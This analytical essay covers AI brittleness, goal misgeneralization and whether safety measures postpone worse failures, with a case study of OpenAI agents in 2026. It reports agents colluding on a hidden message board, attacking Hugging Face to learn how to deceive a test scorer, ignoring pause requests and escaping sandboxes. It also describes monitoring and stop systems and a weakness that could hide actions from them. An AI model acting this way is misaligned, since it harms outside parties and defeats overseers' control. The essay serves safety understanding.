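| Larger model, hardest questions | MMLU | Stayed level or rose |
| Larger model, artificial task | Imitating an optimiser | Rose |
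| Averaging more answers | GPQA | Fell |

The most consistent result was that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked the same question about disconnection.

Models tend to reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

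Setting models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in most of them. Hägele and colleagues suspect that this setting gives a model more chance to go back and correct its mistakes. A model that reasons for unusually long without being set to may have lost track of the problem.

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors were also more coherent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so incoherence rose, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. They conclude that making models larger probably won't eliminate incoherence, which is a weaker claim than Sohl-Dickstein's original idea that intelligence makes behaviour less coherent.

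The artificial task tested that idea more directly. The team trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to the lowest point. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

### From wrong answers to industrial accidents

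Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

If they are right, brittleness offers some protection against an AI that seeks power, because the system would keep losing track of its plan. But the same failure would also cause accidents, and a meltdown is a lot of harm to accept in exchange for that protection.

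Critics have objected that the technical term differs from ordinary incoherence, which means being unable to form a plan or stick to one. In the technical sense, System C in the table is 100% incoherent even though it does its job almost perfectly, and a broken system that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A very capable AI could have tiny errors, all of them random, and still carry out a long plan.

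The team has since revised its summary to refer to "error incoherence", and stresses that it measures the type of error, not the error rate. The new term is clearer, but the inference about accidents still needs a link between the two meanings. METR's time horizons are evidence against that inference, because newer models can complete much longer tasks, whatever kind of errors they still make.

The experiments' comparison of shorter and longer attempts at the same question also can't rule out other explanations. For example, a long chain of plausible reasoning may support more of the possible answers than a short one can. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question itself, even if long reasoning didn't make the model erratic.

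Wrong exam answers also reveal little about a model's goals, since a model that makes the same chemistry mistake every time has simply misunderstood the chemistry. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a clear target, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals. However, the method would classify a harmful plan as bias if a model pursued it on every run. Finding that errors were almost all variance in situations where such a plan could appear would be real evidence against a consistent hidden goal.

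The most serious objection to the argument that brittleness makes AI systems safer is that an inconsistent system can still be powerful. As a rough model, suppose a system's effective power is its capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a consistent purpose. If capability grows tenfold while that share falls from 80% to 40%, effective power still grows fivefold. Similarly, large companies often work against themselves and still achieve things no single person could.

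Hägele and colleagues also make an exception to their forecast. Developers may accidentally reward the wrong thing in training, and a model that learns well will then pursue it consistently. They expect this bias to dominate where training objectives are poorly specified, because greater capability reduces the other errors. They therefore want more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

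### An agent that runs past the coin

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its developers reward the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

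In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably across a wide variety of computer-generated levels. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

After the change, the agent was still skilled but no longer appeared to be pursuing the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards did not favour getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest that going right was easier to learn.

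In goal misgeneralization, a system remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. This requires training varied enough to produce skills that work in new situations, and another goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards. Langosco and colleagues expect both conditions to be common in real-world problems. Varied training can therefore make an agent less brittle while also preparing it to pursue the wrong goal competently.

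The same team found the pattern in other games:

- **A maze with cheese.** In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the agent still went to the corner.
- **A yellow line.** The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

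Scores in such experiments are easy to misread without a baseline. In a rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is little evidence that it was even partly seeking the coin. The small difference may have arisen because the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava and so survived longer.

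The CoinRun agent's failure would be mostly bias on Hägele and colleagues' measure, because the agent repeatedly misses the coin in the same way. But that bias appears only when the coin is moved. In the training levels, the agent looks capable and seems to pursue the intended goal, so few or random errors in familiar conditions are weak evidence of what a system will pursue in unfamiliar ones.

An agent that asks for help when it is uncertain, as a driverless taxi can, might avoid the mistake. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Khanh, 2024) tested this in CoinRun and found that help consistently improved performance. But when the agent's internal state determined when it asked, it asked only after making a mistake. The paper's analysis suggests that this state did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent would have had no reason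 to become uncertain when the coin moved.

More varied training worked better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another team, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected them anywhere. Both fixes required the researchers to know which two goals the agent might confuse.

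### Why more robustness is not always better

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes treating robust skill and robust goals as separate dimensions, whereas people often treat robustness as a single quantity. CoinRun shows the four possible results of a change in conditions.

| | The goal carries over | The goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill carries over** | The agent reaches the coin | The agent runs past the coin to the end |
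| **Skill does not carry over** | The agent falls into a pit on the way to the coin | The agent falls into a pit on the way to the end |

Mikulik considers an agent that loses its skill generally less dangerous than one that stays skilled but pursues the wrong goal. A confused agent achieves little, but a sufficiently capable one with the wrong goal might hinder people who try to shut it down. He writes that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison and describe the risk from failed skill as a risk of accidents.

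The bottom right cell of the table is the clearest case in which brittleness protects people, because the pit stops the agent from reaching a goal its developers never wanted. If they then improve only the agent's skill, it moves into the cell above, where the pit no longer stops it.

However, a system's loss of skill is harmless only where accidents are harmless. A video-game character can fall into a pit without hurting anyone, but a self-driving taxi that no longer recognises a pedestrian can kill. Mikulik's comparison applies better to dangers that require a long series of successful actions, such as resisting shutdown, than to dangers that require only one mistake.

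It can also be hard to tell which dimension has failed, and Mikulik acknowledges that neither has an obvious measure. In the discussion of *2-D Robustness*, readers debated whether an image classifier that mistakes an altered panda for something else lacks skill or has learned the wrong objective. For agents, one reader suggested inferring a goal from an agent's behaviour in new conditions, then measuring how much training another system needs to pursue that goal equally well. If it needs a lot, that would indicate that the first agent was still acting skilfully.

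### Seven hundred agents and a test they could not pass

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. To pass each task in the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data that proved it had exploited a particular flaw. Some tasks were impossible, which the designers had not intended.

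OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI invited two outside investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

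The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the required data without solving the tasks. But after reading about the test, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the data, so they looked for ways to deceive it. That search led them to attack Hugging Face to get clues about the scorer.

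OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause, but agrees that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the scorer. Those beliefs were wrong. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained the data, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents joined anyway because they expected the shared research to be useful, and because they tended to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% soon joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

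### Was the attack a hot mess?

The agents were sometimes disorganised. OpenAI reports that they got in the way of one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Some crashed their own runs during experiments. By July 13, the end of the period the outside investigators examined, the group still had no general method for deceiving the scorer. But it had broken into a real company, which supports the objection that a system can be both disorganised and dangerous.

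The agents in this attack kept trying to get a passing score, which doesn't fit Hägele and colleagues' picture of an industrial accident, in which a system strays from its task. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The attack fits the exception to Hägele and colleagues' forecast much better. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced the cheating. In the paper's terms, rewarding the wrong behaviour adds to bias. The incident does little to undermine the paper as a whole, but it is a good reason not to treat the paper as a general reassurance.

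Nobody can calculate the incoherence of the incident, because the 700 agents in the attack read one another's messages and so were not independent trials. When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a signal to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists the agents' tendency to adopt goals from one another among the causes of the incident.

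Communication also weakens the protection that random failure might offer. Suppose only one agent in 1,000 would set up a message board like this one. A test with 10,000 independent agents would be almost certain (99.995%) to include at least one that did, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Once the board existed, other agents only had to find it, so a rare action by one agent could change the behaviour of hundreds.

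More brittle agents might have done less damage. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress said of the impossible tasks that "instead of gracefully failing, the agents simply bypassed the constraints". An agent that broke down when its usual methods failed would have been less likely to look for a way around the constraints. But an employer would value the same persistence in an agent repairing a difficult software fault.

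### How much the investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

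They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation that training reinforced cheating is OpenAI's own. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Their evidence also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI system that had taken part in the attack. There was too much material for people to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on the model, which they found unreliable at this kind of work. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their warning that they might not have noticed if it had lied. This problem probably affects the account of motives more than the counts of agents and messages, because the model had to interpret long and confusing records to identify motives.

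Not all the investigators treated the incident as a limited failure. Ajeya Cotra wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. The scale of the unauthorised cooperation supports her concern. But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no sign in the reasoning they examined that agents had tampered with their records to deceive people. This behaviour is far from seeking lasting control, although an agent with a different goal could use many of the same skills.

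### Has competence become robust faster than restraint?

The incident tested both of Mikulik's dimensions. The agents kept making progress on unfamiliar systems, so their skills carried over well, but their restraint did not. Although they could state that the attack was out of scope, knowing this rarely stopped them.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced stricter alignment requirements for its models, more isolated test environments, and tighter limits on internet access. It cited both the incident and the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model. The isolation and access limits can contain an agent even when it fails to restrain itself.

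Other cases suggest that the problem extends beyond one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by agents from several large developers. Some agents faked results, some escaped from their test environment, and others did things their users had not wanted. This count doesn't measure the failure rate, because companies now run far more agents on far longer tasks. The number of incidents could therefore rise even if each agent became better behaved.

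Some evidence points the other way. In the Princeton team's airline tests, newer models broke far fewer rules than early ones, so restraint improved in that setting. In Hägele and colleagues' artificial task, larger models also learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. If that held generally, models would acquire the right goals before they became reliable at pursuing them as they grew more capable.

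However, neither result tests what went wrong in July. The airline's customers did not give the agents impossible tasks, and the artificial task had the same kind of target as in training. CoinRun showed that such results are a poor guide to behaviour once conditions change. The best reading of the evidence is that restraint has improved in routine work but has not kept up with competence when a task is very hard and breaking the rules seems to be a way to complete it.

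Training could produce this gap without anyone intending it. If an agent earns a reward whenever it passes a test, persistence and skill increase its reward on almost every task. Restraint affects the reward only when the agent has a chance to break a rule and the developers would notice if it did. Training rewards any violation that helps the agent pass and that the developers miss.

Placing a few coins elsewhere in CoinRun taught the agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Developers could try a similar remedy by including impossible tasks in training and rewarding an agent for stopping and reporting that it can't finish. They would also have to keep it from learning to give up on tasks that are merely difficult, or it would lose the persistence that makes it useful. And while the CoinRun researchers knew they had to move the coin, a developer may not know which limit an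 agent will ignore until it has already done so.

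## Whether preventing small failures makes later ones worse

If developers discover which limits an agent ignores only after it has ignored one, it is better for that to happen while the agent is too weak to do much damage. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go much further, arguing that safety measures can make AI more dangerous because preventing an early failure may only postpone it until the system is more powerful.

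### The doomed climber

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but can't prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her may turn a few broken bones into a death. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** AI will suffer a safety failure at some point.
2. **Getting Worse:** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
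3. **Comparison:** If we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. **Common Decency:** Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, since sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous later.

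The climber argument is the strongest form of the view that brittleness protects people. It allows that brittle systems will do harm, and requires only that more powerful systems would do more if they failed later. It can therefore still be correct after a brittle system does serious harm, which would refute an argument that such systems are unable to do so.

Cappelen and colleagues limit the scope of their argument by counting an event as an AI failure only if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, so a taxi crash or a deleted database doesn't qualify. In their climbing example, the matching definition of failure is a fatal fall, which would exclude the four-foot fall that makes the example persuasive. They say other definitions would also work, but that the choice is delicate.

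### When is an early failure better?

Suppose that without a certain safety measure, an AI system has a 90% chance of failing while it is still weak, at a cost of 10,000 lives. With the measure, it gets safely through this stage but has a 20% chance of failing once it is far more powerful, at a cost of a million lives. The expected numbers of deaths are

without the measure: 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000

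with the measure: 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,000

The measure makes failure 4.5 times less likely, but the late failure is 100 times as bad, so expected deaths are multiplied by 22. For the measure to reduce expected deaths, the chance of the late failure would have to be below 0.9%, or its death toll below 45,000. In this comparison, a safety measure does harm whenever it increases the severity of failure by a larger factor than it reduces the probability.

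These sums assume that nothing follows the early failure. But people might repair the system, carry on and reach the dangerous stage anyway. Let r be the chance that an early failure leads them to avert the later one. Without the measure, the system reaches the dangerous stage with probability 1 − 0.9r, and

expected deaths = 9,000 + 200,000 × (1 − 0.9r)

The table compares this with two versions of the safety measure.

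| Chance that an early failure averts the later one (r) | No measure | Measure prevents only the early failure | Measure also cuts the late risk from 20% to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 209,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 50% | 119,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| 100% | 29,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |

If people learn nothing from an early failure, preventing it saves lives. If the measure that prevents it is useless at the later stage, even a slightly better than 5% chance of learning makes the early failure preferable, because the late one is so much worse. But if the measure also reduces the late risk by a quarter, that chance has to exceed about 33%. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards keep working as systems become more powerful, and on how people respond to early failures.

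### Can safety improve faster than danger grows?

An optimist rejects Certain Failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety would have to improve faster than the potential harm grows, because when disasters are rarer, the longer wait makes the next one worse. Each time the possible death toll rose tenfold, the chance of failure would have to fall by more than tenfold.

They doubt that near-perfect safety is achievable. Every safeguard depends on people or devices that sometimes fail. Near-perfect safety also requires fine control, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. They compare the problem to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. AI might help to build better safeguards, but its power to do harm would also grow, and even a brief period in which that power exceeded the safeguards could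 be disastrous.

The first objection is weaker if a developer combines several safeguards. Two that each miss 1% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.01% if their mistakes were independent, though monitors built on the same model may miss the same actions. The argument also depends on the potential harm continuing to grow. Cappelen and colleagues concede that if harm has a maximum, their argument applies only until AI is powerful enough to cause it. After that, delaying a failure doesn't make it worse. They suggest there may be no maximum, because an AI could do something worse than killing everyone, such as torturing people forever.

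Another reply, which challenges Getting Worse, is that even if people cannot prevent every failure, they could still mitigate the damage. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible.

They add that mitigation can change when failures happen. Suppose harm grows with the square of time, so that a failure in year 10 causes 100 units of harm. If a measure makes the failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date stays the same, but the expected harm rises to (25 + 225) / 2, or 125 units, because a later failure adds more harm than an earlier one avoids.

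However, they accept that some measures both prevent failures and make them less harmful, like handles on the cliff that help the climber hold on and that she can grab if she falls. Denying an agent permission to delete a database, for example, prevents one kind of accident and limits the damage from others, at least until the agent is skilled enough to get round the restriction.

### Would an early failure teach anyone?

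Some critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, accept that safety measures may make the first failure worse, but say the total harm is what matters. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, yet fewer people die. This case is like the first row of the table, where r is zero.

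Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. The destruction of the village might prompt precautions that save the town. They also warn that AI which seems safe may attract more funding and so bring a final disaster sooner. Other holists expect the benefits of advanced AI to outweigh even a catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to gamble on.

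Learning from failure can also be a reason to provide safety measures. A climber who breaks her ankle may learn more than one who has a minor fall, and a later, more serious AI failure might likewise teach people more than an earlier, smaller one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk, which climbers use for grip, makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This reply is weak because learning from one fall can change how people approach the next climb. Cappelen and colleagues admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks that only a serious fall would end climbing for good.

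In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider which accidents might lead to a ban on more powerful AI. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely to happen. It must also be clear that an AI system caused the accident, and people must not think that a small adjustment would have prevented it. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them for it.

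Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that *AI Survival Stories* fails to show that extremely powerful AI would enter destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, Getting Worse also loses some of its support, because more powerful AI would not necessarily do more harm.

In an online discussion of the climber argument by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that it overlooks the main measure AI safety advocates want, a pause in development. A pause stops the climb, so it doesn't fit the Comparison premise. Another reader said developers seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising way to make AI do what people intend. If so, withholding safety measures might not keep AI weak.

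A related argument is that when AI systems are helpful and honest almost all the time, people may hand over responsibility without checking the results. If the systems visibly betrayed their users now and then, people would be more careful and might stay in control for longer. Traffic engineers have removed signs and road markings for a similar reason, so that uncertain drivers would slow down.

But deliberately making AI untrustworthy would cause harm and would not correct a system's hidden goals. Competition and the law also make it unlikely that any company would try. Accidental failures could still make people more careful, if people notice them and do more than make a quick repair.

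### The training pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly tests whether early failures make people more cautious. AI systems clearly carried it out, but it was small by the standards of the climber argument, and better security for OpenAI's tests might have prevented it. The criteria in *AI Survival Stories* suggest that it was more likely to lead to repairs than to a ban.

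OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research computing clusters. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

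During this time, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. The monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools, but now it had to cover all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for the company's stronger models. If staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they were supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitored. On August 18, many Astra tasks were still paused, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold.

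Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were insufficient. On September 20, a research model found a gap in the network filtering of its restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch also failed. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

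OpenAI ended that second pause on October 1, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its leading models, according to the company, as quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this only on October 23. Before restarting, OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used, and said it had found no trivially easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

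In November OpenAI described a central stop system called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a model must get Control Room's permission before producing output, and that every task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. Once a person or monitor decides to stop a task, the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests, just as a driverless car can stop when it is uncertain. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) notes that the 35 seconds exclude the time taken to notice a problem.

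Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments that summer, then restarted most of them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since delayed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a general halt. OpenAI released two new models on November 17. Staff at both companies said that some unreleased models were harder to control.

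OpenAI did learn from the failures. Its monitor detected the September escape, whereas in July the agents had acted for days before the company found out. But training resumed after each set of repairs, and more powerful models followed. In the terms of the worked example, the repairs may have lowered the late risk by an unknown amount, but they did not stop the climb, so Cappelen and colleagues could reasonably call them chalk.

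Some evidence also supports Getting Worse. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but that a newer model, able to work for long periods, often kept trying and looked for ways out of its restricted environment. The earlier models' lack of persistence had limited the damage they could do.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a shared limit to their models' capability until they can monitor the models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). When he published the proposal on November 22, no companies had agreed to such a limit. They would first have to agree on how to measure capability, which is difficult because each company trains its models on different data.

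### Failures that nobody notices

People repair the failures they notice, so hidden flaws make up a larger share of those that remain. In spring 2026 a group of OpenAI agents took over a German website for programmers and used it as their own forum, but this became public only in September, according to CNews. If OpenAI didn't know about it either, the company missed a warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

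An obvious failure can lead investigators to less obvious ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. METR and Redwood Research also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

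Suppose a system has 20 equally dangerous flaws, and only ten of them cause failures that people notice. After developers fix those ten, the system appears to have stopped failing, although half the danger remains. If they then build a more powerful system with the same hidden flaws because this one seems safe, the next failure could be much worse.

Developers can find some hidden flaws by attacking their own systems, as OpenAI did before it resumed training in October. This gives them much of the information that an early failure would, with less risk to outsiders. The more they can learn this way, the weaker the case for letting brittle systems fail in the world.
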